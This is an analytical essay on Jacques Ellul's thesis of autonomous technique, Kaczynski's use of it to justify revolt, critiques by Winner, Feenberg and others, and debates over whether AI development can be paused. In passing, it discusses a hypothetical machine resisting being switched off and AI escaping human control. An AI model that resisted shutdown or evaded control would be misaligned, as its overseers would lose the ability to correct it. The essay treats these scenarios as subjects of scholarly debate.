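# Jacques Ellul's thesis of autonomous technique and the claim that AI cannot be stopped

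## How Kaczynski used Ellul to argue against reform

Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) was a French sociologist who argued that technique had come to develop by its own logic and no longer by human choice. By technique he meant every method that people work out rationally for the sake of efficiency, in administration and propaganda as well as in machinery. He set out this thesis in *The Technological Society*, which appeared in French in 1954 and in English in 1964. In a foreword to the English edition, he called his forecast a probability that people could still overturn. Some writers now use the thesis to argue that nobody can stop the development of AI.

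Ted Kaczynski (1942–2023) was an American mathematician who left academia in 1969 and moved to a cabin in Montana. Between 1978 and 1995 his mail bombs killed three people and injured 23 others. After he threatened more killings, The Washington Post and The New York Times jointly published his 35,000-word manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, in September 1995. Kaczynski took much of its account of technology from Ellul, but not its conclusion.

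### The evidence for the debt

Kaczynski's brother David recalled that Ted considered *The Technological Society* his "bible", as the writer Doug Hill reported on The Society Pages in 2012. (The Washington Examiner's *Jacques Ellul's technological nightmare* attributes the word to Ted himself.) Kaczynski, however, said that he had already known half of what he read in the book, and he told a psychiatrist who interviewed him in jail that he was delighted to find someone "saying what I've already been thinking".

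Kaczynski's papers are better evidence of Ellul's influence on him than anyone's memory. An essay he wrote in 1972, six years before the first bomb, already refers to *The Technological Society*, according to a list of archive documents in Encyc's *Theodore John Kaczynski*. The list comes from the footnotes of the political theorist Sean Fleming, who studied the journals, notes and drafts that the FBI took from the cabin. Fleming concludes in *Searching for Ecoterrorism* (2024) that Kaczynski drew his critique of technology mainly from Ellul. By the time Kaczynski wrote the manifesto, he had read Ellul on technology, propaganda and revolution, but none of Ellul's books on anarchism.

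UnHerd's *Is anti-tech terrorism the wave of the future?* (2021) summarises an earlier study in which Fleming traced the manifesto to Ellul, the British zoologist Desmond Morris and the American psychologist Martin Seligman. Kaczynski drew on Morris and Seligman for the manifesto's psychology, which centres on what he called the "power process", the idea that people need goals that take effort and a fair rate of success in reaching them. He thought industry had made survival easy and left people with substitutes such as hobbies and sport.

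The commentator Steven Hayward wrote that Kaczynski "had even corresponded with" Ellul, and Mosaic's *The Unabomber, Technology, Nihilism, and a World without Moral Order* (2023) reprinted the sentence. The known papers do not confirm this. The correspondence series in Kaczynski's archive at the University of Michigan begins with his arrest in 1996, two years after Ellul died. Encyc's list includes letters to anarchists, environmentalists and academics, but none to Ellul. Kaczynski did write to strangers in the 1970s, including Friends of the Earth, so an early letter to Ellul is possible.

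### The argument against reform

In his manifesto, Kaczynski argues against reformers, who want to keep modern technology and protect freedom from it by law, custom or better design. He begins with a general argument about history. He claims that a small change that runs against a long trend does not last, and that a change large enough to last alters the whole society in ways nobody can predict. Reformers who see this will hold back, or will retreat once the disruption starts, so he concludes that only people willing to accept an unpredictable upheaval can make lasting changes. This argument has no evident source in Ellul, and it is not really about technology, since it would apply equally to reforming any other long-established trend.

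Kaczynski next argues, as Ellul had, that nobody can remove the bad parts of technology and keep the good ones. His example is medicine, which depends on chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, and on equipment that only a rich industrial society can supply. Ellul called this inseparability "monism" and dismissed the hope of escaping it as an illusion. Kaczynski's reason is that the parts depend on each other, so removing one makes others fail. Ellul's reasoning was slightly different, because he also held that a technique and its use are one thing, so nobody can approve of the method and blame only the way people apply it. Kaczynski's argument from dependence doesn't show that every harmful part must stay, since doctors need chemistry but lose nothing when governments ban chemical weapons.

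He then argues that technology is a stronger social force than the wish for freedom. He pictures two neighbours, one more powerful than the other. The strong one keeps demanding land and keeps settling for half of what he asked, until he owns all of it. Several observations support the picture:

- A new device may start as an option and end as a necessity. Nobody had to own a car at first, but cities then changed shape until most people could no longer walk to work.
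- Each advance looks desirable taken singly, so there is never a sensible moment to refuse. It would have been absurd, Kaczynski concedes, to resist the telephone.
- People, and then the whole economy, come to depend on each innovation and cannot go back.
- Laws and customs lapse sooner or later, while the technique they held off is still available.

Most of this restates two of Ellul's ideas with American examples. One is automatism, his claim that people adopt the most efficient method without making any real choice. The other is self-augmentation, his claim that each technical advance calls forth others, so that technique grows without anyone deciding that it should. Kaczynski is closest to Ellul on irreversibility. Ellul's first law of self-augmentation was that technical progress cannot be reversed within a given civilisation, and Kaczynski repeats the claim, including the limit to a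 given civilisation. Ellul has no counterpart to the quarrelling neighbours, or to Kaczynski's claim that scientists work for rewards while their opponents work only to prevent a loss and relax after any victory.

The last step in Kaczynski's argument, that revolution is easier than reform, depends on that point about motives. He says people will take great risks for a revolutionary movement, as they did in France and Russia, because it offers a new world, while a reform movement offers only to fix one problem. He therefore thought it easier to overthrow the whole technological system than to keep lasting restraints on genetic engineering alone. The revolution he called for need not be armed or sudden, and it would target the economic and technological basis of society rather than its governments.

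Ellul does not support Kaczynski's claim that revolution is the easier way. In *Autopsy of Revolution* (1969), he treated a revolt against technological society as the one that mattered, but he also observed that past revolutions had left the state stronger. Kaczynski's own argument also has an internal difficulty. If every social arrangement eventually breaks down, so will the one that keeps industry from returning after the revolution. Kaczynski expected many people to be eager to restart the factories, so he proposed destroying them and burning the technical books, but this would at most postpone industry's return.

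### The passage on intelligent machines

Three paragraphs of *Industrial Society and Its Future* concern artificial intelligence. Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people can. People then either let the machines make their own decisions or keep control over them. In the first case, he expects people to pass decisions to the machines one after another because the results are better, without a deliberate handover or a seizure of power. Eventually the decisions that keep society going become too complex for any human being to make, and by then "turning [the machines] off would amount to suicide".

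In the second case, a tiny elite controls the large systems and no longer needs anyone else's labour. The elite might exterminate everyone else, persuade them to have fewer children so that their numbers shrink, or keep them comfortable but without purpose, like domestic animals.

The first case applies Ellul's idea of automatism to judgement. People adopt the better method each time, and nobody chooses where this leads. Ordinary dependence is enough to produce this outcome, so the case does not require Ellul's stronger claim that technique governs itself.

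The inventor Ray Kurzweil reprinted the passage in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and named its author only on the following page. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, read it in a preprint in 1998. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous, but in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) he admitted that he "saw some merit in the reasoning in this single passage". He took it as a case of unintended consequences in complex systems, like antibiotic resistance. He added that robots, engineered organisms and nanobots can copy themselves, a danger the passage doesn't mention. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant abandoning research in whole fields.

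Kurzweil's (2000) reply, *Promise and Peril*, quoted the manifesto's paragraph on medicine, at first attributing it only to "one observer". Kurzweil agreed with Kaczynski that the benefits and risks of technology are deeply entangled, but disagreed about the balance between them. He argued that giving up broad fields would be economic suicide in a competitive world and would drive the work underground, to less responsible people. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a guideline against building devices that can replicate in a natural environment. That proposal assumes that the bad parts of technology can be separated from the good at a small enough scale. The reply doesn't mention Ellul, although he had the idea before Kaczynski did.

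### Competition in place of efficiency

In *Anti-Tech Revolution: Why and How* (2016), written in prison, Kaczynski made the case against reform on different grounds. His argument centres on what he calls self-propagating systems, meaning any system that tends to promote its own survival and growth or to produce others like itself. Examples include living organisms, nations, corporations, churches and political parties. He argues that such systems arise wherever conditions are rich enough, and that natural selection then favours those that gain power in the short term, regardless of the later consequences.

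Kaczynski illustrates this with rival kingdoms in a forest. The kingdom that clears the most land feeds the most people and fields the largest army. A king who spares his trees because he foresees that clearing them would ruin the soil loses his kingdom to a neighbour who clears his. He argues that rational control of a society fails in the same way, because a government that planned for the distant future would lose ground to rivals that did not. A government without rivals would face the same contest among its own factions. Once transport and communications span the globe, the surviving systems compete over the whole planet, and Kaczynski expects them to wreck it.

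Ellul's mechanism, by contrast, does not require rivals. In his account, an engineer or administrator compares methods, and calculating which is the most efficient settles the choice. The result would be the same under a single world government. Kaczynski's later theory does not even require modern technique, since the forest kingdoms have none, and his kings may fully understand that they are doing harm. In 1995 he had mentioned competition only in passing, when he wrote about small firms that must adopt new technology to stay in business and about nationalism as "a great promoter of technology".

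The two theories also differ over what could help. If rivalry is the cause, an agreement that all the rivals could enforce would relieve the pressure, so Kaczynski has to show that no such agreement can last. If Ellul is right, the parties would go on measuring everything by efficiency even under such an agreement. Talk of an AI race is much closer to Kaczynski's 2016 argument than to Ellul's.

### Whether violence follows

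Ellul offered no programme. As Hill notes on The Society Pages, he insisted in *The Technological Society* that he meant to diagnose and not to prescribe, and his 1964 foreword appealed to the responsibility of individual readers. Kaczynski demanded the destruction of the system and killed people in pursuit of that goal. Ellul, a Protestant lay theologian, argued in *Violence* (1969) that violence belongs to the realm of necessity, from which he believed faith could free people, and that a Christian could never justify it. On that view, a bomber gives in to necessity. Kaczynski ignored Ellul's religion altogether.

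Someone who accepts Ellul's premises but doesn't share his faith might still reach Kaczynski's conclusion. The argument would need at least three more premises: that people can break the system by force, that the world would be better afterwards even counting the deaths, and that killing is a permissible means.

The first fits badly with Ellul, who thought that technique absorbs the movements that resist it. In *The Unabomber And The Future Of Industrial Society*, the anarchist David Watson, writing as Fulano (1996), quoted Ellul and drew the natural inference that absolute intransigence would have no predictable effect on a "vortex that absorbs and neutralizes every opposition". He put his hope in everyday mutual aid and trust. Kaczynski avoided the difficulty by weakening the thesis. He did not think technique was invincible, because he expected economic, environmental and psychological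 stresses to make the system vulnerable for a time, and he thought a revolution could succeed only then.

The other two additions are moral claims, and the case for killing depends on them. Kaczynski accepted that a sudden breakdown would kill many people, because the world could not feed its population without advanced technology, but he argued that freedom and dignity matter more than a long life. In *The Unabomber's Ethics*, the philosopher Ole Moen identifies the decisive assumption as the belief that any bombed-out world, however much suffering it takes to get there, is better than any future technological civilisation. Fleming adds that Kaczynski saw nature as a violent struggle and killing as a natural part of human life. Radical environmentalists of the period shared much of his hostility to industry, but they held life sacred and, with few exceptions, limited themselves to sabotage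 and civil disobedience.

The ideas were more than a pretext, though. Kaczynski wrote in his journal in 1971 that his motive was "simply personal revenge", a line prosecutors emphasized. Fleming points out that the same entry directs the revenge at "the whole scientific and bureaucratic establishment", and that only the ideology explains why he chose scientists and executives over people he held personal grudges against. A doctrine that rules out every reform leaves its believers with resignation or revolt, and Ellul's bleaker pages come close to such a doctrine. That is a good reason to ask whether reform really is impossible, but it isn't evidence either way.

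Kaczynski's support for the thesis does not refute it either. In 2012 the Heartland Institute, which disputes climate science, put his face on billboards in Chicago as a man who still believed in global warming, and soon withdrew them. Whether the climate is warming does not depend on who believes it, and the same is true of claims about how technology behaves. Joy made the same point when he wrote that calling Kaczynski a Luddite "does not dismiss his argument". The technology writer Kevin Kelly also describes technology as a self-directing whole, but he welcomes it as a source of freedom. A technique that people refused and kept refusing could refute the thesis. Kaczynski himself suggested a candidate, the genetic engineering of human beings, when he predicted that any barrier against it would break down, "probably sooner" rather than later.

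## Winner and other critics on whether technique governs itself

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner asked why so many novelists, scientists and philosophers have believed that technology is out of control. He started from Ellul's *The Technological Society*, although he thought its formulations "idiosyncratic and often flawed".

Winner keeps Ellul's broad concept of technique and agrees that much technical change happens without anyone deciding its overall direction. But he rejects Ellul's picture of discovery as a steady accumulation, because historians of science find conflict and abrupt changes of course. He also objects that Ellul treats science and technique as the same thing, and he doubts Ellul's claim that the ideals of ancient Greece and medieval Christianity held technique back. Winner finds actual suppression in more ordinary settings,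 such as Nuremberg in 1578, where the city council destroyed a craftsman's lathe because he had arranged to sell it to a goldsmith.

Winner restates Ellul's idea of self-augmentation, that each technical advance leads to others, as a conditional claim. Technique will expand rapidly if people everywhere want innovations, if organised groups work on them in every technical field, and if existing techniques offer material for new combinations. The evidence is that people often make the same invention independently. The anthropologist A. L. Kroeber argued that if neither Alexander Graham Bell nor Elisha Gray had produced the telephone in 1876, someone else would have done so at about the same time. After Hiroshima, the physicist Werner Heisenberg reasoned similarly that if Otto Hahn had not discovered uranium fission, perhaps Enrico Fermi or Frédéric Joliot would have done so a few years later.

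Such cases suggest that one inventor's refusal makes little difference, but they don't show that a refusal by every inventor would fail. They are also a biased sample, because the record omits inventions that several people could have made but nobody pursued.

### Losing control without an opponent

Winner calls the accumulation of unintended consequences technological drift. People introduce many technologies, each for narrow reasons, and the effects combine in ways that no person or institution foresaw. He takes one example from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto. In the 1960s, the Skolt Sámi reindeer herders of Sevettijärvi in Finland replaced their skis and dog sleds with snowmobiles, which had consequences they had not chosen. They could now round up the herds in a single operation, so they stopped staying close to the animals in winter, and the tame reindeer went wild. Fertility fell,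 possibly because the chases strained pregnant females. Many families could not afford to buy and run the machines, so they sold their reindeer and gave up herding. A highly egalitarian society became a hierarchical one "almost overnight".

Winner thinks drift is more than bad luck. For example, planners could have predicted and limited the rising noise of cities, but did not try. He thinks modern societies count on new technology to do more than its makers planned, and accept that some of the unplanned effects will be harmful. The people who suffer those harms also tend to organise too late, because they learn that their interests were at stake only after the damage is done.

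Winner uses "technological imperative" to mean that a technology works only if people rearrange its surroundings to suit it. A society that wants cars, for example, has to provide factories, repair shops, fuel supplies and roads. The obligation also acquires moral force. Once people rely on electricity for the basic activities of life, anyone who opposes building enough power stations looks stupid or mad. The imperative is conditional, since it binds people only while they want to keep driving. But driving can be hard to give up, as Kaczynski observed of cities that had changed shape around the car.

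Reverse adaptation happens when people adjust their ends to fit the means they have. In *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff*, Hanks and Hanks (2015) say the word "educated" now suggests having measurable and marketable skills rather than wisdom. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* similarly applies Ellul's thinking to standardised tests in American schools. Once the tests are in place, everyone concentrates on improving the results and loses sight of the purposes of education.

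Winner's explanation for the loss of control doesn't require technique to have intentions. It combines a real process of change with people's disposition to let that process continue with little interference. He also grants that many changes are voluntary, and says he would accept any list of them a reader sent him. His thesis is therefore weaker than Ellul's, and more hopeful, because people can change a disposition.

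Winner's political remedy is to treat technologies as a form of legislation. A road network or a power grid determines how people live much as a law does, so the people who will live with it should have a say before anyone builds it. Winner prefers technologies that non-experts can understand, that people can alter later, and that create little dependence. He also proposes "Luddism as epistemology", in which people would disconnect a system for a while to learn how much they depend on it, then decide whether to reconnect it. But nobody could safely switch off the systems people would learn most from disconnecting, such as the electricity supply.

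### Abstraction, efficiency and evidence

Ellul writes that technique "pursues its own course" and "tolerates no judgment from without", and critics object that he treats an abstraction as if it could act. Winner answers that social scientists do the same with "society", "family" and "bureaucracy", and can hardly avoid it. He also reads the metaphor as deliberate, meaning that people have put so much of their lives into their methods and machines that people and technique must now move together. This defence justifies writing about technique as an actor, but it doesn't show that doing so explains anything. A sentence about technique explains something only if someone can restate it in terms of what engineers, officials, firms and customers do, as Winner did for self-augmentation.

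A political version of the objection holds that talk of technique hides the people who benefit from it. Seymour Melman, a critic of the American arms industry, wrote that "Men may be captives, but only of other men", and Marx had held that a capitalist stands behind the machinery that seems to rule the worker. One example in Hanks and Hanks fits Melman's view better than Ellul's. In 1957 the US Congress capped what nuclear operators would have to pay after an accident, because full insurance would have made the plants too expensive. Hanks and Hanks present the law as a case of large-scale technology overriding social resistance, but they also connect it with corporate lobbying, and legislators voted for it.

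Ellul's best reply, as Winner reconstructs it, is that an elite merely has "a comfortable seat for the ride", and that if the directors were replaced, their successors would have to take the same course. Researchers can test this claim by comparing what happens to the same technology under different owners and governments.

Another objection is to Ellul's automatism, the claim that people adopt the most efficient method without any real choice. This assumes that there is a most efficient method, but efficiency compares output with input, and somebody has to decide what counts as each. In *Questioning Technology* (1999), the philosopher Andrew Feenberg gives the example of steamboat boilers. For decades, boilers on American steamboats exploded and killed passengers, while owners resisted paying to make them safer. Congress imposed effective standards in 1852, and engineers eventually stopped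 regarding the safety features as a sacrifice of efficiency, because this political decision had changed what counted as a proper boiler.

Hanks and Hanks reply that Ellul need not claim that every step increases efficiency. Technological societies also produce failures, such as the Betamax video recorder and the Apple Newton, an early handheld computer. They argue that it is enough for people to pursue and justify techniques in the name of efficiency. Reverse adaptation strengthens the reply, since people tend to count what their instruments can already measure. But on this reading, automatism no longer describes individual choices. The remaining claim is about which reasons win arguments, and it could be true in some fields and false in others.

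The most damaging charge is that nothing could refute the thesis. Winner himself complains that Ellul's concept expands to cover any subject and resists contrary examples. If planning or public opinion seems to restrain technique, Ellul describes both as products of technique. An early reviewer, a sociologist cited in The New Atlantis, thought the thesis unfalsifiable because it was largely true by definition. The difficulty shows in pollution control. Power stations caused acid rain, and the response included chimney scrubbers and a market in emission permits. Most people would call that public control of a technology, but Hanks and Hanks, following Ellul, describe it as technology solving a problem that technology created.

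Ellul's defenders have two answers. Some, including his translator John Wilkinson, say that he exaggerated on purpose, to make readers see where their enthusiasm was leading. That may excuse the book's tone, but a deliberate exaggeration is not evidence that a particular technology can't be stopped. The better answer is Ellul's own caveat that events might prove his forecast wrong. He did not say how to recognise such events, but coal power suggests a rough test. Scrubbers allow a power station to go on burning coal, whereas a law that closed the station, with no cheaper source of power to replace it, would be a defeat for technique on any reasonable reading.

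### The bicycle and the Minitel

Other critics of determinism have studied how particular designs came about. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker set out an approach called the social construction of technology, with the bicycle as their main case. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s partly because it was dangerous, while women and older riders considered it unsafe. Because these groups wanted different things, there was no single test for the best design, and makers tried many.

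The air-filled tyre of 1888 had a similar history. Its supporters offered it as a cure for vibration, which racing cyclists did not consider a problem. Spectators laughed when it first appeared on a racetrack, until they saw how fast it was. By the end of the 1890s, the low-wheeled "safety" bicycle with air tyres had become the standard.

The bicycle case counts against automatism, because which bicycle was most efficient depended on whose purposes prevailed. It does not count against Ellul's larger claim, because every group of riders wanted a better bicycle of some kind, and speed, which anyone can measure, did much to settle the dispute over tyres. In a 1993 essay, *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty*, Winner also objected that studies of this kind explain where devices come from but neglect their later effects on society and overlook people who had no say in the design.

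Feenberg argues that the public can redesign technical systems even after experts have built them. One of his examples is the Minitel, a small terminal that the French telephone administration began giving to households in the early 1980s to give them access to directories and other information services. Hackers found a way to send messages through the network, and users took up anonymous chat, much of it in search of company or sex. They turned an information service into a means of communication, which its planners had not intended.

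In his later work, Ellul described modern techniques as so interlinked, above all by computers, that they behave as one system. The Minitel, as a national network, is much closer to such a system than a bicycle is, so it shows that users can impose their own purposes on one. But nobody was trying to limit the Minitel, and the chat gave people more reason to use it. The boilers are harder for Ellul to explain, since a public judgement about acceptable deaths overrode the owners' calculations. But the law only made steamboats safer and did not reduce their number.

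Hanks and Hanks defend Ellul by saying that individual technologies are contingent while the larger tendency is not. The distinction is reasonable. An economy, for example, can grow steadily while individual firms fail. But the tendency is made up of individual technologies, so it would change too if people regularly refused or redirected large technical systems. A defender who denied this would again make the thesis impossible to refute.

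### Mumford and the faith in progress

The American historian and critic Lewis Mumford (1895–1990) shared many of Ellul's fears but put more weight on belief. *Totalitarian Technics* (Brosnahan, 2025) describes Mumford's "megamachine" as the fusion of human labour and technical apparatus into a single system of control. His earliest example was the workforce that built the Egyptian pyramids, so a megamachine could exist without modern machinery, but it needed people who accepted their place in it.

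The modern form of that acceptance is what Mumford called the myth of the machine, the belief that developing technology inherently improves human life. People who hold it welcome a product because it is new, and blame any harm on misuse. If they also believe that nobody can stop the process, they will not try. Their inaction can help the process continue, which will seem to prove them right.

Conor McGlynn, a doctoral candidate in public policy at Harvard, applied Mumford's idea to AI in a March 2026 essay for Compact. He starts from a speech in which Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, described a consensus in San Francisco that artificial general intelligence would arrive within three to five years and be able to extend its own capabilities without human input. Schmidt spoke of passing through the eye of a needle to reach a "promised land". McGlynn argues that enthusiasts and many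 of those who fear extinction share this faith in the destination and differ mainly over the chances of reaching it. When AI harms learning or threatens jobs, he says, people blame schools and workers for failing to adapt. He concludes that such background beliefs limit which policies people consider possible. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes the related argument that the prevailing "common sense" about AI makes its present course "appear inevitable".

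McGlynn shows that people talk about AI in religious terms, but not that such talk drives the building of AI more than profit or rivalry does. He also conflates expecting great benefits from AI with believing that it cannot be stopped. Someone may expect those benefits and still think that governments could halt AI, and people who campaign for a pause evidently don't regard the process as unstoppable.

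Mumford's remedy has a further weakness. He wrote that "the gates of the technocratic prison will open automatically" once people choose to walk out, but Winner's technological imperative explains why the gates might stay closed. For example, a commuter who no longer believes in cars still has to get to work, and will keep driving until enough other people agree to pay for trains.

### What evidence could test

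A narrower claim survives these criticisms. In societies that reward innovation, people tend to adopt effective techniques, rearrange their surroundings to suit them, and then adjust their aims, which makes each technique harder to abandon as more comes to depend on it. This tendency allows for exceptions, but the claim still makes predictions. If one laboratory holds back a discovery, others with similar knowledge and resources should soon make it. Refusals should also succeed more often before a technique spreads than afterwards, and if they succeeded just as often afterwards, that would count against Winner's account of dependence.

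Reverse adaptation is testable too, for example with AI scribes, the programs that record and summarise medical consultations. Supporters promise that scribes will let doctors give patients more attention. Brosnahan asks whether doctors will use the time saved that way, or whether clinics will fit in more patients and collect more data. Researchers could record what a clinic says the scribes are for, then track consultation lengths and patient numbers for several years after it adopts them. If clinics kept the longer consultations even when shorter ones would pay better, that would be evidence against reverse adaptation. Evidence for it would be clinics shortening consultations and beginning to say the scribes were for higher throughput.

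## Ellul's thesis in the argument over whether AI can be stopped

Most of the people who apply Ellul to AI are philosophers, theologians and essayists. They agree that AI is a good example of what he meant by technique but disagree about whether, on his account, anyone could stop it.

### What writers on AI take from Ellul

B.W.D. Heystee (2023), in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, replies to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Center for AI Safety, who warn that a future machine could escape human control. Heystee calls something out of control if it acts against human interests or purposes and there is no obvious way to bring it back into line with them. On Heystee's reading of Ellul, a society organised around efficiency already fits that definition, so the danger is present now and doesn't depend on any particular machine. The methods Bostrom considers for confining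 a superintelligent computer can't be applied to a way of organising society. Heystee also expects calls for a pause to fail, because the social forces behind AI "do not listen to such calls" and AI grows out of problems that earlier techniques created, such as the need to process huge quantities of data.

This definition treats two problems as one. A society that overvalues efficiency can still switch off a server, but it would lose that option if the machine resisted being switched off. Heystee accepts that such a machine could threaten humanity, so the argument identifies a present danger without ruling out the future one.

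The prediction about pauses relies on Ellul's claim that the bomb was a necessary stage in developing nuclear energy. But the first reactor ran in Chicago in 1942, more than two years before the first bomb, although it was part of the bomb project. Canada and Japan later generated nuclear power without building bombs. Heystee concedes in a footnote that if enough individuals made a stand, they could change the direction of society in ways nobody can foresee.

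In *Société technicienne*, Audrey Vandenbroeck applies Ellul's thesis to a particular pause proposal. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful AI systems for six months. No pause followed, and Vandenbroeck thinks Ellul could have predicted this from what he called Gabor's law, that people will do whatever they can do. The failure is weak evidence for the law. The pause would have been voluntary, with no penalty for competing firms that ignored it, so almost any theory of business would have predicted the same result. The essay's bluntest statement that nobody can tell scientists to stop their research comes from another theologian, Paul Tillich.

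Gabriel Azaïs, in *Artificial Intelligence, or the End of Technics*, criticises the same letter from the other side. He thinks its talk of nonhuman minds that might replace humanity feeds a myth of all-powerful technology, which distracts from more ordinary criticism of what AI does to people. Google engineers gave an example of this myth when they called a network designed by their AutoML system its "child". Azaïs argues that AI works only because people have already broken their thinking and their institutions into tasks a computer can handle, and that the machine's apparent autonomy reflects the passivity of the people around it. If that is right, the system is more vulnerable to refusal than either its promoters or the letter's signatories suppose, though his argument doesn't show how enough people would come to refuse at once.

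Other readers use Ellul against claims of inevitability. The philosopher Nolen Gertz wrote in Commonweal in September 2023 that critics misread Ellul as a fatalist, because his pessimism came from seeing that human decisions drive technology. Spencer Greenhalgh, in *two things that bug me about arguments that generative AI is inevitable*, quotes Ellul against the view that since generative AI is here, the only responsible course is to learn to use it. Greenhalgh thinks this view lets people skip the moral questions, as Ellul said technical societies do.

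Benjamin Caraco's *Jacques Ellul* (2026) reviews two new volumes edited by the political scientist Patrick Chastenet, a friend of Ellul's. Caraco reads Ellul's work as a call to see clearly the technologies that their promoters present as inevitable, and reports that Chastenet wants people to stop treating AI as sacred. He also notes that Ellul emphasizes individual action more than collective action. That is a serious limitation for anyone trying to stop AI, because a pause would need governments and firms to act together.

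Two 2026 essays on refusing AI start from authorities other than Ellul. Brad East's *You Don't Have to Use AI* (2026) draws on C. S. Lewis's complaint about communists who told him to help the revolution because it was bound to come. *Against the Machine*, by the novelist Paul Kingsnorth, begins with the computer scientist Vernor Vinge's 1993 forecast of machines more intelligent than people. East defends a person's freedom not to use AI. That freedom is much easier to secure than a halt to building AI, but a writer who never uses a chatbot has no effect on what a laboratory trains next.

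Leaders of AI laboratories, officials and campaigners for a pause in AI development seldom mention Ellul. The clearest exception is Allan Dafoe, director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, who wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he named Ellul, Mumford and Winner as scholars who had treated technology as an agent. He thought later historians were right to look for the people making decisions, but wrong to dismiss the large trends the older scholars had noticed.

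### Inevitability without Ellul

The inevitability claim that matters in politics draws very little on Ellul. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the United States Senate's hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, where William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA testified that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds a more sweeping version of the claim in essays by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who present advanced AI as the natural result of thousands of years of progress.

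In *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage*, from The Convivial Society, L. M. Sacasas argues that people who believed AI was inevitable would not need to work so hard to impose it. His examples include Ohio State University, which mandated the use of AI, and Purdue, which made "AI competency" a graduation requirement. This is a fair criticism of how AI is promoted, but it doesn't settle whether AI is inevitable, since people also spend money to speed up things they expect to happen anyway.

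Kevin Kelly argued in *What Technology Wants* (2010) that inventions arrive in a roughly fixed order. Technoccult describes his connection with Ellul as indirect. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) apply a similar argument to AI in *The future of AI is already written*. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and they end the essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Their first evidence is simultaneous invention, as with the telephone, the jet engine and the modern process for smelting aluminium. They then point to similarities between societies that developed separately for more than 10,000 years. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, he found irrigation, currency, street grids and a standing army. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, which is close to Ellul's automatism.

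The comparison is selective. Mesoamerican craftsmen put wheels on toys but did not build carts, and the Aztecs had no iron tools. Convergence over thousands of years also does not show whether people can hold a technology back for twenty years.

Their stronger argument is that a country that refuses a technology with a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage will fall behind rivals that accept it. Since AI could in principle do any task, they expect it to give a larger advantage than any earlier invention. Kaczynski made a similar argument in 2016.

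Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, replied that the argument assumes that humanity's ability to coordinate cannot change. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, argued that people can at least choose which technologies to develop sooner. Barnett and colleagues concede that "delaying or regulating" the use of a technology may be possible. They claim that nobody can forgo it forever, which is compatible with most pause proposals, since these ask for a delay until developers meet stated conditions.

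Some critics also find determinism among supporters of a pause. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) describes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt, as fatalistic because it predicts catastrophe unless governments intervene. But that prediction is conditional, and nobody would campaign for a halt they thought impossible.

### Why a chosen trend can look autonomous

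Dafoe has argued since 2015 that both determinists and their critics can be right, depending on how strong military and economic competition is. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he responds to the saying that technology merely opens a door by arguing that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". In his account, many groups may ignore a new technology at first, but once one group gains an advantage by adopting it, the others must do the same or lose resources to that group.

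Competition between firms can make technological progress look like a law of nature. Dafoe mentions Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which let people predict progress years ahead. That growth depended on firms deciding to spend money. They kept spending because their rivals did, and a single firm that stopped would hardly have changed the trend.

Suppose two laboratories would both prefer a joint halt to a race, but each fears being the only one to stop. Both will race, and anyone watching will see steady progress that neither laboratory wanted. An enforced agreement could stop the race without changing what either of them wants. If breaking the agreement would earn a laboratory $10 billion, and inspectors would catch it half the time, any fine above $20 billion would make cheating lose money on average. This calculation fails if the gain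 from cheating is so large that the winner could ignore the fine. Inspectors would then have to find the forbidden work before anyone finished it.

The case for a pause is that such inspection looks more feasible for AI than for most technologies. Only a few companies can train the most capable models. Training them takes very large numbers of advanced chips, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on those chips. Large data centers are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. These advantages may not last, since better algorithms let developers do the same work with fewer chips, and governments that fear losing access to chips have a reason to make their own. Dafoe draws a cautious lesson from his theory. He wants people to put their effort where it will have a lasting effect, and warns against giving them "a naive model of what's possible".

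Beliefs about rivals affect the race too. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) concludes that if artificial general intelligence becomes inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, compares such beliefs to a bank run, in which depositors ruin a sound bank because they expect it to fail. He also criticises recent forecasts that humanity will gradually lose control, including one by Kulveit and colleagues, for leaving out organised opposition.

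### Technologies that governments restrained

Past restraint of a technology is good evidence against the claim that AI cannot be stopped only if the technology worked and powerful people wanted it. Barnett and colleagues make this point about nuclear power, which countries could give up without losing much because they had coal and gas. They admit that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, but reply that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible.

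Human germline editing, which changes the DNA of embryos in ways their descendants inherit, has a similar weakness as a test. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Some parents and researchers do want the technique, but it can cause unintended changes, and most couples who risk passing on a serious disease can screen their embryos instead. American start-ups began raising money in 2025 to develop germline editing. The barrier to its use has held better than Kaczynski expected, but no method is yet both safe and clearly better than the alternatives.

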